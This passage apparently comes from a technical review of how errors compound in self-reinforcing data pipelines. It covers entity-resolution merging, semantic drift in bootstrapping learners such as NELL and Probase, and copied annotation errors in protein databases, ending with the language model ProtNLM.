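In most of these methods, the matcher finishes before clustering begins. Verified merging and the system of Wang, Zheng and Yang also run the matcher during clustering. Older research examined systems in which a merge changes the evidence for the next comparison.

*Swoosh* (Benjelloun, Garcia-Molina and Menestrina, 2009) treats matching and merging as one process. When two records match, the system replaces them with a combined record and compares that with the rest. Suppose records match if they agree on at least two fields. Record A has a name, a phone number and a town, while B has the same name and phone number plus an email address. Record C has only A's town and B's email address, so it matches the combined record but neither A nor B alone. If A and B are the same company, merging finds a match that pairwise comparison would miss. If they are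 different companies, the system adds C to a record that mixes the two, based on a combination of fields that exists only because of the false merge. Taking the transitive closure of the pairwise matches would not have added C, because C matched neither original record.

Decisions about one entity can also affect decisions about another. Bhattacharya and Getoor (2007), in *Collective Entity Resolution in Relational Data*, give an example with four papers:

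1. W. Wang, C. Chen, A. Ansari
2. W. Wang, A. Ansari
3. L. Li, C. Chen, W. Wang
4. W. W. Wang, A. Ansari

The Wang of paper 3 is a different person from the Wang of the other three papers, and the two Chens are also different people. Matching names alone would wrongly link the Wangs of papers 1 and 3, and comparing co-authors' names would reinforce the error, because both Wangs wrote with a "C. Chen". Bhattacharya and Getoor's system makes its safest decisions first, so it starts by merging the three Ansaris, whose name is rare. The Wangs of papers 1, 2 and 4 then share a co-author, which strengthens the case for merging them. The system counts the two Chens as a shared co-author only if it has already merged them.

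They tested this collective method on three collections of author names, choosing the best threshold for every method. F1 was as follows:

| Method | CiteSeer | Physics preprints | BioBase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each author's own details | 0.980 | 0.974 | 0.568 |
| The same, with closure | 0.990 | 0.967 | 0.559 |
| Co-authors' names as well | 0.981 | 0.975 | 0.710 |
| The same, with closure | 0.991 | 0.972 | 0.753 |
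| Collective | 0.995 | 0.985 | 0.819 |

The gain was largest on BioBase, a biology database in which 84 of the 100 names tested belonged to more than one author. In CiteSeer, only 3 of 1,185 names were shared, and comparing names alone was nearly enough. Closure made little difference in most cases, as expected when each method has its own threshold.

Linked decisions can thus correct errors that separate decisions would make, but they can also spread errors further. If the system wrongly merges the two Chens, the Wangs of papers 1 and 3 appear to share a co-author, which becomes evidence for wrongly merging the Wangs too. Gui and Shen's proof that a false merge damages only the two entities it joins doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that all the matcher's other answers stay correct. Bhattacharya and Getoor's program can't undo a merge, so they made its first merges cautious.

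In their simulations with 100 invented entities, the collective method was most accurate when each entity had about two neighbours. At eight neighbours, it did worse than comparing details alone, because many different entities then had neighbours in common. Similarly, in a procurement database, sharing a large public buyer that deals with hundreds of suppliers would be poor evidence that two suppliers are the same company.

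### A single pass over a fixed set of records

Benchmark runs test complete pipelines, but they usually process a fixed set of records once, so no new record is matched against a cluster that is already wrong. The matchers in the two 2026 comparisons of clustering methods also compare only pairs of records and don't take clusters as input. The effects that Han and colleagues measured therefore can't arise in these tests.

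A threshold that works well on a small dataset could also become too low as the dataset grows. In Lauren and colleagues' synthetic data, the best threshold for closure was 0.3 with 5,000 records, 0.93 with 50,000 and 0.97 with 7 million. Size is not the only cause, since these are different datasets and the best value for the 6.9 million HIV records was only 0.6. But a larger population contains more people or companies that look alike. A pipeline that sets its threshold on its first few thousand records and never adjusts it could therefore make more and more false merges, even if its matcher doesn't change.

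A pipeline can also add a new kind of link to a store, for example by matching on phone numbers as well as names. Zheng and Xu (2026), in *A Symmetric Layer-Union Audit of Component Collapse in Hierarchical Procedural Corpora*, studied a similar change outside entity resolution. They linked passages from manuals and other documents by near-identical wording, by shared document, and by both. In a collection of government-service documents, the largest group held 1.3% of passages when linked by wording, 1.6% when linked by document, and 98.8% when linked by both. A group can grow this way even if every link is correct. In a collection of repair guides, the largest group's share rose from under 0.2% to 41.6%. The other four collections did not collapse, and their largest groups held 1.5% to 13.8% of passages with both kinds of link.

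Re-clustering all records after each batch would keep a pipeline from carrying over its old merges, but the clusters would be somewhat unstable. Leiden and label propagation both make random choices. Over five runs on the same HIV records, about 14,000 of Leiden's clusters (0.7%) and about 90,000 of label propagation's (4.7%) changed. Lauren and colleagues suggest fixing the random seed, which makes a run repeatable on the same data but doesn't keep clusters stable when new records arrive. In a knowledge base, other statements already refer to those clusters. If a company's cluster splits in two, the pipeline must assign the company's industry class, contracts and address to one half or the other. The same problem arises with incremental methods, which re-cluster only the affected records.

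## Histories of extraction systems that learned from their own output

Some older extraction programs learned from their own results using a method called bootstrapping. A builder gives the program a few seed examples of a category. The program searches a large body of text for phrases that occur around the seeds, uses those phrases as patterns to find new examples, and repeats the cycle with the new examples added to the seeds.

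Mitchell, Betteridge and colleagues (2010), in *Never Ending Learning*, show how this can go wrong with a list of cities:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Seeds | Paris, Pittsburgh, Seattle, Cupertino |
| Patterns found around them | "mayor of X", "live in X" |
| New examples | San Francisco, Austin, denial |
| New patterns | "X is home of", "traits such as X" |
| New examples | anxiety, selfishness, Berlin |

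"Live in X" is a reasonable pattern for finding city names, but it also matches "live in denial". Once "denial" is on the list of cities, the system uses it to learn the pattern "traits such as X", which has nothing to do with cities. The system also keeps adding real cities such as Berlin, so the list can look accurate for some time.

Semantic drift can begin with correct entries. McIntosh and Curran (2009), in *Reducing semantic drift with bagging and distributional similarity*, give the example of a list of women's first names that turns into a list of flowers after the program adds Iris and Rose, which are both women's names and flowers.

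### NELL's first 67 days

The Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), a program at Carnegie Mellon University, began reading the web in January 2010 and was still running in 2017. *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) describes its first run, in which it was given 123 categories and 55 relations, with 10 to 15 examples of each, and a collection of 500 million web pages.

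NELL had four components that proposed new statements. One learned text patterns, and another learned the layout of lists and tables on web pages. A third learned what names in a category look like (a phrase ending in "peak" is probably a mountain), and the fourth learned rules for inferring some relations from others. NELL accepted a statement if one component was more than 90% confident in it or if several components proposed it. It then retrained the components on the enlarged knowledge base, and it never removed a statement it had accepted.

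The text component calculated its confidence as 1 − 0.5^*c*, where *c* is the number of accepted patterns that found the candidate. Four patterns give 94%, which was enough to accept the candidate without support from any other component. The formula treats the patterns as independent evidence, but a single wrong example can lead the system to accept several bad patterns at once.

After 66 rounds, NELL had accepted 242,453 statements. Human judges checked a random 100 from each third of the run:

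| Rounds | Statements accepted | Estimated precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% |

Samples of 100 have a margin of error of 6 to 10 percentage points, too small to explain the fall. Carlson and colleagues attribute it to NELL finding the easiest facts first and to its mistakes leading it to make more mistakes. The run can't show how much each contributed, because no second copy of NELL read the same pages without learning from its own output.

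The decline was uneven across categories. In a separate check of seven randomly chosen categories, precision for card games fell from 40% to 20% to 0%, as gambling spam filled the list with phrases like "deposit casino bonuses free online list". Precision across the seven categories, weighted by the number of statements accepted, fell from 92% to 58%, much like precision in the store as a whole. Without card games, it fell only from 95% to 94%.

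Failing categories also tended to grow faster late in the run. Carlson and colleagues checked seven relations as well, making 14 categories and relations in all. Four of these gained more statements in the last third of the run than in the first, and three of the four ended with precision below 50%. The other ten gained fewer, and all ended with precision of at least 80%. The sample is small, but the pattern makes sense, because a program eventually runs out of real cities to add but can keep finding spam. A sudden rise in a category's growth could therefore be a useful warning sign.

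The list of emotions is an example of a category that drifted. Mitchell and colleagues' slides show that it began with entries such as "shame" and "guilt" and patterns such as "tears of X". By round 100, it had 2,636 entries and 490 patterns. Recent additions included "policy relevance" as an emotion and "browser with JavaScript X" as a pattern.

### From cookies to files

NELL's best-known error began when it classified "Internet cookies" as a baked good. From the sentence "I deleted my Internet cookies", it learned to treat things that people delete as baked goods. It then added computer files to the category after reading a sentence about deleting files. The blog Moral Machines (2010) quotes Tom Mitchell, who led the project, as saying that this started a "whole avalanche of mistakes". Mitchell corrected the original error and restarted the category.

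Carlson and colleagues explain how a similar phrase, "persistent cookies", got past two of NELL's components. NELL had correctly classified cookies as baked goods, so its text component learned the pattern "X are enabled in", which comes from sentences about web browsers, and used it to extract "persistent cookies" as a baked good. The component that classified names by their form had learned that phrases ending in "cookies" were usually baked goods, so it gave the phrase the same label. Because both components supported the phrase, NELL accepted it.

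Requiring two sources works best when their errors are independent. Here, both components had learned from the same belief, which was true but contained an ambiguous word. Deleting "Internet cookies" would leave that belief in place, and NELL could learn the same bad pattern from it again.

### What held NELL's errors back

NELL's designers relied mainly on coupling, which means training many learners together under rules that their outputs must satisfy. Different components' outputs for the same phrase should agree, and the two sides of a relation must belong to the right categories. The designers also declared some categories mutually exclusive, so NELL would not accept a phrase as a city if it had already accepted it as an emotion.

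Mitchell and colleagues' slides include a controlled test of coupling, with 44 categories, 27 relations and ten rounds of learning:

| Learner | Precision, categories | Precision, relations |
|---|---|---|
| Text patterns alone | 41% | 69% |
| Page layouts alone | 59% | 91% |
| Both, coupled | 90% | 95% |

This is strong evidence that coupling helps, though the test ran for only ten rounds and doesn't show which of the rules mattered most. NELL's first run used coupling throughout, and its precision still fell to 57%, so coupling seems to have slowed the drift without stopping it.

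Mutual exclusion also depends on which category a phrase is assigned to first. It cannot prevent a wrong assignment if the phrase is not already in a competing category, and if the phrase is already in the wrong category, the rule keeps it out of the right one.

People reviewed NELL's inference rules even during the first run. One rule they later rejected was that any team that plays basketball plays in the NBA. NELL's knowledge base held 35 examples that supported the rule and none that contradicted it, presumably because it had little information about other leagues. The rule would have assigned the NBA to 35 teams whose league NELL didn't know.

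From round 100, people also checked the statements themselves every ten rounds, spending about five minutes on each category or relation. At the first check, 45 of the 182 categories and relations needed major correction. A quick remedy was to delete everything a category had gained after a certain round.

Two accuracy figures for NELL are in circulation because one predates people's cleaning of its knowledge base and the other follows it. The earlier figure, 74%, is the average for the first 67 days, as given in Carlson and colleagues' paper. *Aiming to learn as we do, a machine teaches itself* (eSchool News, October 2010) reported the later figure, 87%, for a store of 390,000 facts. Mitchell and colleagues' slides show precision falling from 90% to 75% and then 71%, before reaching 87% after the cleaning began. For a knowledge base without human review, 74% is the relevant figure, and the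 57% for the newest statements is a better guide to its future accuracy.

### NELL's later years

By July 2017, NELL had about 117 million candidate statements and held 3.8 million of them with high confidence. It could now delete statements it no longer accepted. Carnegie Mellon University's *Never-Ending Learning for Deep Understanding of Natural Language* (2017) reports that NELL's mean average precision rose from 0.30 to 0.55 on 31 categories and relations, tested on the 1,000 most confident predictions for each. This score is higher when correct statements rank above wrong ones.

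NELL improved with human help. *Never-Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) reports that people identified 85,088 wrong statements during the first 802 rounds, and the team also added new components. There was no comparison run, so nobody can tell how much NELL would have improved without this help.

Precision still varied greatly between categories. It was well above 95% for rivers, body parts and physiological conditions, but well below 50% for machine learning authors and for capital cities of countries. Many of the supposed machine learning authors were computer scientists from other fields, for whom NELL had no competing category. After NELL had found the real planets, it continued searching and added "asteroid ida". It listed "quarterback" as a position in sports teams, but also "cloud layer", because it had learned to classify phrases ending in "layer" as positions.

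The team also developed a way to estimate accuracy without human labels, from how often components agree. Suppose three components answer the same yes/no questions and make errors independently at rates *e*₁, *e*₂ and *e*₃. Two components agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the rate *a*₁₂ at which the first two agree satisfies

2*a*₁₂ − 1 = (1 − 2*e*₁)(1 − 2*e*₂).

The three pairs give three equations, which are enough to find all three error rates if each component does better than chance. For example, agreement rates of 74%, 66% and 62% imply error rates of 10%, 20% and 30%.

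NELL's components sometimes shared errors, so the team used a version of the method that treats independence as likely but not certain. On 15 categories, its accuracy estimates differed from the true values by less than one percentage point on average. In 2018, the running system did not yet include it. No such method can detect an error that every component makes. If all three components accept "persistent cookies" and everything like it, the method will rate them as perfectly accurate because they always agree.

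### Smaller learners that ran many times

NELL ran once, but researchers could run smaller bootstrapping programs repeatedly, changing one thing at a time. In 2007, Curran and colleagues introduced mutual exclusion bootstrapping, which grows several categories in parallel. The program discards any word or pattern that qualifies for two categories in the same round.

Murphy and Curran, in *Experiments in Mutual Exclusion Bootstrapping*, report that the best earlier result was 78% accuracy on the first 50 words in each category. They also tested "stop" categories, which exist only to absorb words that would otherwise cause drift. These raised average accuracy from 69% to 75% over ten runs with the categories in random order. Mutual exclusion bootstrapping works poorly for categories that overlap, such as nationalities and languages, since "French" belongs to both.

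McIntosh and Curran tested a later version of the method on 16 million biomedical abstracts. It started with five seeds for each of ten categories, such as diseases and drugs, and added 1,000 terms to each. Precision was 90.3% for the first 200 terms and 62.0% for the last 200.

They then added a filter that compares each new term with the first 100 terms on the list and with the five most recent. Similarity here means appearing in similar contexts. The filter calculates

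drift score = average similarity to the first terms / average similarity to the latest terms

and rejects the new term if the score is below 0.2. A low score means that the term fits what the list has become but not what it was at the start.

| When the filter ran | Precision, terms 1–200 | Precision, terms 801–1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 90.3% | 62.0% |
| After learning had finished | 90.2% | 62.1% |
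| Before each new term was added | 90.5% | 79.3% |

Filtering the finished list removed many wrong terms, but other wrong terms took their places. Filtering during learning also kept the learner from picking up bad patterns from wrong terms, and this raised precision for the last 200 terms by 17.3 points. This is better evidence of compounding than NELL's decline because the learner used the same text and seeds each time, so a shortage of easy terms can't explain the whole fall in precision.

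The choice of seeds also made a large difference. With ten random sets of correct seeds, an older program called Basilisk had an average precision between 58.3% and 78.8% on its first 100 terms. On average, any two runs shared only 18% of those terms. A system like NELL might therefore have developed quite differently with other seeds.

*Joint Bootstrapping Machines for High Confidence Relation Extraction* (Gupta, Roth and Schütze, 2018) introduced BREX, which starts with example sentence contexts as well as example pairs of entities. In its joint version, a new item must come from a reliable group of patterns and resemble one of the accepted contexts. F1 averaged 0.87 on four relations, compared with 0.74 for the previous best method. The design was meant to find more true statements as well as keep out false ones, so the gain in F1 doesn't measure how much drift it prevented.

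### Finding the points where drift starts

Li, He and colleagues (2018), in *Diagnosing and Minimizing Semantic Drift in Iterative Bootstrapping Extraction*, tried to trace errors back to the items that introduced them, which they call drifting points. Some drifting points are themselves wrong. For example, one web page listed New York among "various countries", so the system added New York to its list of countries, which could then bring in other cities. Others are correct but ambiguous, such as "chicken", which is both an animal and a food.

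Their main dataset came from Probase, a Microsoft project that had collected statements like "a dog is an animal" from 326 million sentences. Probase searched for fixed patterns like "X such as Y" and used the statements it had already stored to interpret ambiguous sentences. For example, "food from animals such as pork, beef and chicken" could be listing foods or animals. If the store already contained "chicken is an animal", the program could choose animals and conclude that pork and beef were animals too. The store grew from 16.8 million distinct statements after the first round to 90.5 million, but precision fell from over 90% to under 50% within five rounds.

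To find drifting points, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on several clues, including:

- how closely the items that a statement brought in resemble the category's original members
- how many incompatible categories also claim the statement's subject
- how well chains of extraction from the first round support the statement and the items it brought in.

The researchers generated the training labels automatically. A statement counted as reliable if it came from more than four different sentences in the first round. If a reliable animal had led the program to extract a reliable food, the program labelled the animal a drifting point. These rules labelled only about 7% of items, and the classifier learned from those labels to judge the rest. On hand-labelled data, 93% of the items the classifier flagged were drifting points, and it found 95% of all drifting points.

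The cleaning program deletes a drifting point that is wrong and withdraws everything extracted because of it. If the drifting point is correct but ambiguous, the program keeps it and re-examines each sentence that the point helped to interpret. For the sentence about pork, beef and chicken, the program compares the evidence that each item is a food with the evidence that it is an animal. The scores total 2.47 for food and 0.53 for animal, so the program withdraws its earlier interpretation of the items as animals. Once no sentence supports a statement, the program removes it and anything that depended on it.

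Li and colleagues compared this method with others on 20 categories, using 10,498 hand-labelled statements:

| Method | Errors removed | Correct statements kept | Precision afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 0% | 100% | 43% |
| Mutual exclusion | 16% | 98% | 46% |
| Checking entity types | 15% | 97% | 48% |
| Ranking by random walk | 58% | 65% | 56% |
| Removing drifting points | 91% | 94% | 89% |

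Mutual exclusion rarely removed a correct statement but missed most errors, partly because nobody can specify in advance which of millions of categories exclude each other. Removing drifting points did far better overall, but for Asian countries it discarded 31% of the correct statements.

The paper also reports that precision rose from 30% to 89% on a second dataset and from 41% to 81% on a third. These gains are hard to interpret because the hand-labelled patterns it describes for those datasets were already 88% and 83% correct before cleaning.

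Li and colleagues attribute most drift to a small number of questionable early extractions, or drifting points. The cleaning results support the claim that most errors can be traced to drifting points, but not that there are few of them. The hand-labelled Probase data include 3,405 drifting points and 5,979 errors, though the sample may contain an unusually high share of drifting points.

Li and colleagues' success also helps explain why McIntosh and Curran's filter failed when it ran after learning had finished. The filter removed wrong terms but left their consequences in place. Li and colleagues could undo such consequences because they had a record of which statement had led to which extraction.

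### What carries over to language models

These older learners had almost no information beyond their lists and the text around each phrase. A language model has been trained on text that distinguishes browser cookies from food, so it should avoid many of NELL's more absurd errors. That training doesn't help with obscure suppliers, just as it didn't help the models in Chen's experiments with invented companies. The error rates of NELL and Probase are therefore a poor guide to those of a modern pipeline.

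The loop is still much the same. A pipeline that uses stored companies as examples for its next search is bootstrapping, even if it never retrains the model. Probase is an even closer match for a pipeline that puts stored facts in the prompt. Its stored fact that chickens are animals changed how it read a sentence about food, much as Ardwen's stored class could change how a model reads "pumps". A language model would probably read the chicken sentence correctly without help. It is more likely to rely on the store when the sentence is ambiguous and the name is unfamiliar, and errors in the store are also hardest to notice in those cases.

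## Audits of protein databases that copy annotations

Protein databases provide the longest record of accepted errors affecting later decisions. Machines can cheaply read a protein's sequence of amino acids, but finding out what the protein does takes laboratory work, which scientists have done for only a tiny fraction of known proteins. For most of the rest, software looks for a stored protein with a similar sequence and copies its annotation, the label describing its function. The newly labelled protein then enters the database, where the software can copy its annotation to other proteins.

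Levy, Ouzounis and colleagues (2005), in *Probabilistic annotation of protein sequences based on functional classifications*, distinguish two ways that copying annotations can introduce errors. The software may copy a correct label to a protein that does something else, or it may copy a label that was already wrong. Only the second compounds an earlier error, but both leave the same kind of mistake in the database.

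### An audit against laboratory evidence

In *Annotation Error in Public Databases* (2009), Schnoes, Brown and colleagues checked the labels of enzymes, proteins that speed up chemical reactions. They chose 37 families of related enzymes. The members of each family carry out the same reaction by the same mechanism, and experiments had shown which amino acids that reaction needs.

The audit covered 7,255 proteins that four databases listed as members of these families. People review the entries in Swiss-Prot, while software supplies most of the labels in TrEMBL and GenBank NR. Schnoes and colleagues included KEGG, a database of metabolic pathways, to see how far errors had spread to a secondary source. To pass, a protein had to match the sequence patterns of its broad superfamily and of its specific family, contain the amino acids its supposed reaction needs, and score above a similarity threshold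 set for that family.

In Swiss-Prot, the error level was close to 0% for most families. In the other three databases, it averaged between 5% and 63%, depending on the superfamily. For ten of the 37 families, more than 80% of the labels were wrong in at least one database. The table gives average error levels for three of the six superfamilies:

| Superfamily | GenBank NR | TrEMBL | KEGG |
|---|---|---|---|
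| Terpene cyclase | 5% | 8% | 3% |
| Crotonase | 12% | 32% | 46% |
| Enolase | 24% | 22% | 22% |

The audit's own verdicts held up well. Laboratories later tested 27 of the proteins, and the audit had classified 26 of them correctly.

About 85% of the errors in GenBank NR were labels more specific than the evidence supported. For example, a protein's sequence might show that it belonged to the enolase superfamily but not that it was a mandelate racemase, one enzyme in that group. Such mistakes are easy to make in these superfamilies because their members have similar sequences but carry out different reactions, so the error levels found in them can't be generalized to whole databases.

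Swiss-Prot's good result is also limited to the functions of these enzymes. *Can inferred provenance and its visualisation be used to detect erroneous annotation?* (Bell, Collison and Lord, 2013) cites an earlier estimate that 33% to 43% of Swiss-Prot's annotations of features within sequences were wrong.

Human reviewers can also miss copied errors. In *Clustering the annotation space of proteins*, Kunin and Ouzounis (2005) grouped Swiss-Prot entries by label and checked whether the sequences in each group were similar. One worm protein, labelled "subunit H" of a cellular pump, had only 96 amino acids, while true H subunits have more than 400. Related proteins from cows and humans had the same wrong name.

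### What the rising error level shows about copying

Schnoes and colleagues also sorted the GenBank NR entries by submission year. Almost none of the 1993 submissions in these families had a wrong label, compared with about 40% of those from 2005. Copying wrong labels to new entries would produce such a rise, and Schnoes and colleagues name it as a primary cause.

The trend alone doesn't prove it, because the mix of proteins may also have changed as genome projects submitted thousands of proteins that nobody had studied individually. If more of the new proteins had only distant relatives with known functions, copying even correct labels would have produced errors more often.

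Schnoes and colleagues looked for copying more directly by drawing a network of similar proteins and tracking its growth year by year. Proteins that had a wrong label early on often gained similar neighbours with the same wrong label. For example, one protein labelled as a mandelate racemase has the sequence and essential amino acids of a different enzyme, fuconate dehydratase, and 11 very similar proteins share its wrong name. This pattern suggests that the name was copied from protein to protein, but software could also have compared each of the 12 proteins with a genuine mandelate racemase and made the same mistake 12 times. The audit couldn't determine which happened because the records don't show where the labels came from.

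Proteins can also share a wrong label because the software compared them all with the same faulty model. Many pipelines use statistical models of domains, the building blocks that recur in different proteins. Wong, Maurer-Stroh and Eisenhaber (2010), in *More Than 1,001 Problems with Protein Domain Databases*, found that over 1,000 of the 10,340 models in the Pfam database included segments that look alike in unrelated proteins for purely physical reasons. One such model linked a fungal protein to bacterial proteins that bind nutrients outside the cell, although they shared only a signal peptide, a short stretch that directs a protein out of the cell. A faulty model can mislabel thousands of proteins even if no label is copied from one protein to another. These errors are easier to repair than copied ones, because correcting the model and rerunning the software can fix them all.

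The audit gives firmer evidence that errors persist. Schnoes and colleagues later rechecked a random sample of 111 of the 1,112 wrong entries they had found in GenBank NR. The label was unchanged in 96% of them. Only three had a corrected label, and one no longer had a label for its function. Errors persist partly because GenBank preserves what researchers submitted and leaves corrections to them, so the wrong labels can still be copied until the researchers fix them.

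### Errors that only copying explains

A spelling mistake is better evidence of copying than a wrong function, because software that compares sequences is unlikely to introduce one. Promponas, Iliopoulos and Ouzounis (2015), in *Annotation inconsistencies beyond sequence similarity-based function prediction*, found 99 protein entries with "putaitve" instead of "putative". Of these, 62 fell into eight families, as one would expect if software had copied the label between similar proteins.

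However, six of those eight families came from a single genome project, so one typing mistake in that project's files could account for many of the entries without a long chain of copies. The example shows that software copies labels mechanically, but not how far a typical error travels. Such errors are also hard to remove. Goudey, Geard and colleagues (2022), in *Propagation, detection and correction of errors using the sequence database network*, still found the misspelling in 83 GenBank records and 46 records in RefSeq, a related database, although many of the earliest entries had been corrected.

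Promponas and colleagues also describe a more serious error that is easier to trace. In May 2010, a database released an entry for a fungal protein that appeared to be two proteins joined together. One half was a nucleoporin, part of the pore in the wall of the cell nucleus, and the other was aconitase, a metabolic enzyme. Promponas and colleagues found no evidence that the aconitase half belonged there and attribute it to errors in assembling the genome. Between November 2012 and April 2014, four nucleoporins from other fungi entered the databases under the name aconitase. These proteins don't resemble aconitase, so the label can't have come from a comparison with the real enzyme. It probably came from the 2010 entry, because they resemble its nucleoporin half.

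Bell and colleagues looked for copying on a much larger scale by tracking identical sentences through successive releases of UniProt, which consists of Swiss-Prot and TrEMBL. In 2012, TrEMBL contained 26.7 million sentences, but only 8,131 different ones. Across both databases, they found 8,355 sentences that had at some point disappeared from the entry where they first appeared but remained in other entries.

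According to one of these sentences, a protein might help make lipopolysaccharides, molecules in the outer layer of some bacteria. Curators removed the sentence from the original entry and added a note that the belief was mistaken. The sentence stayed in a second entry for another ten releases, or about three years.

Bell and colleagues examined 122 of the sentences that had outlived their source. They judged 36 (30%) to be wrong in the entries where they remained, while 29 (24%) differed from the updated original only in wording or similar details. Another 28 were accurate, and the remaining 29 were too widespread or too unclear to classify. In a subset of 65 chosen to avoid a bias towards short sentences, 25% were wrong. A missing source is therefore a better reason to inspect a statement than to delete it automatically.

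Swiss-Prot, the reviewed database, also copies from TrEMBL, the unreviewed one. Over 8,500 sentences in Swiss-Prot seem to have appeared first in TrEMBL. Curators should have reviewed these sentences before adding them, but because each database takes annotations from the other, agreement between them is weak evidence that an annotation is correct.

Copied text can also spread from one database to another. In *On Patterns and Re-Use in Bioinformatics Databases*, Bell and Lord (2017) traced a sentence that appeared in the PRINTS database around 1999 and in InterPro in 2000. It spread to a second InterPro entry in 2008, at about the time it disappeared from PRINTS. Someone who checked only InterPro would have seen nothing unusual.

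### Percolation models

Researchers had modelled the spread of annotation errors mathematically before these audits. A 2002 paper called it percolation and analysed a simple database. Gilks, Audit and colleagues extended the theory to databases organised in levels, and compared the quality of the levels, in *Percolation of annotation errors through hierarchically structured protein sequence databases* (2005). Bell and colleagues summarise such models as showing that accuracy declines as a database grows.

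The earlier formula for a growing store gives a simplified picture of why this happens, though it is not the equation that Gilks and colleagues used. Suppose software labels each new protein by copying from a stored protein chosen at random. With *f* again as the wrong share of the store, let *e* be the chance that a correct label doesn't suit the new protein. The new label is wrong if the source was wrong, or if the source was right but its label didn't suit the new protein, so the chance of an error is

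*f* + (1 − *f*)·*e* = *e* + (1 − *e*)·*f*.

This is the straight line *e* + *b*·*f* with *b* = 1 − *e*. The share of wrong labels eventually reaches *e*/(1 − *b*) = *e*/*e* = 1, so every label is wrong. This happens because wrong labels are copied and no new knowledge enters to replace them.

Laboratory tests supply that knowledge. If scientists test a share *t* of the new proteins and label them correctly, the long-run wrong share becomes

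(1 − *t*)·*e* / (*t* + *e* − *t*·*e*).

The table shows the results for *e* = 5%, starting from a small database in which experiments have confirmed every label.

| Software copies from | New proteins tested | Wrong after thousandfold growth | Wrong in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any entry | None | 29% | 100% |
| Any entry | 1% | 28% | 83% |
| Any entry | 5% | 24% | 49% |
| Tested entries only | 5% | 5% | 5% |

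Copying only from tested proteins reduces errors far more than testing a few more proteins does, because it limits every chain of copies to one step. However, the closest tested protein is often a more distant relative than the closest protein of any kind, which makes a copied label more likely to be wrong. Even if this doubled *e*, the error rate per copy, to 10%, only about 10% of labels would be wrong.

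Real software usually copies annotations from the most similar entry instead of a random one, which should concentrate errors in some protein families. Schnoes and colleagues found error levels from 0% to 90% across families in the enolase superfamily, but other causes could also produce this pattern.

### Evidence codes and lost sources

As a safeguard, biologists use evidence codes, which are standard tags that show what supports an annotation. "Inferred from Direct Assay", for example, means that someone tested the protein itself, while other codes indicate a comparison of sequences. A program can use the codes to select only tested proteins, which it can't do reliably with words such as "putative" or "likely" because they have no fixed meaning.

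The Gene Ontology, a shared vocabulary for what genes and proteins do, combines these codes with a rule about sources. Under its guidelines, curators who annotate a protein because it resembles another should name the other protein and use only annotations based on experiments. The last row of the table shows this policy.

UniProt does something similar with rules that assign annotations to whole groups of proteins. According to *UniProt*, the database's 2023 overview, UniProt checks each unreviewed entry at every release against all the rules in its UniRule system, which had 8,280 rules in 2022. Correcting a rule can therefore update all the entries that depend on it. The 2025 overview, also called *UniProt*, reports that 9,141 new rules in a second system produced about 120 million predictions, or roughly 13,000 per rule.

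None of this helps when an entry doesn't show where its label came from. Schnoes and colleagues found proteins labeled "mandelate racemase/muconate lactonizing enzyme" in three databases. The label suggests an enzyme that carries out two reactions, but no such enzyme exists in that superfamily. It is the name of a Pfam domain model that covers enzymes with many different functions. The entries didn't mention Pfam, so readers couldn't tell that the label described a broad group.

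Goudey and colleagues measured how often sources are missing in 123 million bacterial records from GenBank. About 89 million records (73%) had structured information about where their annotations came from. Among these, about 10% pointed to an entry that no longer existed under that identifier. Some of those entries may have disappeared for harmless reasons, such as a merger of duplicates, but the count also excludes sources that still exist but whose labels have changed. Goudey and colleagues conclude that tracing an annotation to its source is "near impossible". That seems too strong for records with an active source, but a correction can't reliably reach every copy when more than a quarter of records list no source.

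Relying strictly on tested sources would also leave many proteins without a specific label. Goudey and colleagues compared 10.6 million bacterial proteins that had an enzyme label with tested proteins that had the same label. Of these, 19% shared less than 35% of their sequence with even the closest tested protein. An earlier analysis of BRENDA, an enzyme database, found less than 25% similarity for almost 20% of enzymes. These labels are doubtful, but some may be correct because distant relatives can have the same function.

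Software could use a confidence score to select which labels to copy. Levy and colleagues developed one and tested it on 28,088 enzymes, hiding the label of each in turn. Copying the label of the most similar enzyme was wrong 0.45% of the time. Their method marked its labels as certain for 90.6% of the enzymes, and 0.21% of those labels were wrong, compared with 0.34% for simple copying at the same coverage. About 9% of the less certain labels were wrong.

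These error rates are far below those Schnoes and colleagues found. The test used only enzymes from established classes with several known members, so a correct label was always available to copy. A newly sequenced protein may have a function that no stored label describes. Goudey and colleagues add that many annotation programs already calculate confidence scores, but databases rarely store them.

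### Names from a language model

The newest source of protein names is ProtNLM, a Google Research language model that takes a protein's amino acid sequence and writes a name for it in English. In 2022, UniProt held more than 200 million sequences, over 50 million of them named only "uncharacterised protein", according to EMBL-EBI's *Natural language processing for rapid protein annotation*. ProtNLM annotated about 49 million proteins, according to MaizeGDB, a database of maize genetics.

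ProtNLM's developers told UniProt (2022) that they trained it on existing protein names from both Swiss-Prot and TrEMBL, after removing or standardising names they considered unsuitable. That cleaning can catch a name like "uncharacterised protein", but probably not a well-formed name on the wrong protein. The model could therefore learn some of the errors that earlier software left in TrEMBL. A later version could also learn from names that ProtNLM assigned, unless its developers exclude them from the training data.

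From late 2022, UniProt combined many ProtNLM models instead of using one. Like NELL's components, these models can all make the same mistake if they learned it from the same data.

Evidence about the model's errors is mostly indirect. *Uncovering new families and folds in the natural protein universe* tested the idea that a model would give similar proteins many different names if it were guessing. It compared groups made up entirely of proteins of unknown function with groups of well-understood proteins. The variety of names differed significantly between the two kinds of group but was very low for most groups of either kind. Low variety doesn't show that the names are right, because a model can give a whole family the same wrong name.

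Published accuracy scores for this type of model may also be too high. *Rethinking Text-based Protein Understanding* (2025) found that information from the training data had leaked into the benchmarks for models that describe proteins in words, so a model could score well by recalling that information. It also found that the usual measures of text quality fail to assess the biology. For example, a sentence can share most of its words with the correct description and still name the wrong reaction.

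Other work tries to identify proteins that a model handles badly before anyone relies on its output. Emory University (2026) describes a "random neighbor score" for the numerical representations that protein language models produce. Representations with poor scores often failed to capture meaningful biology. The score could be used to screen annotations before they enter a database, although a model can represent a protein well and still misname it.

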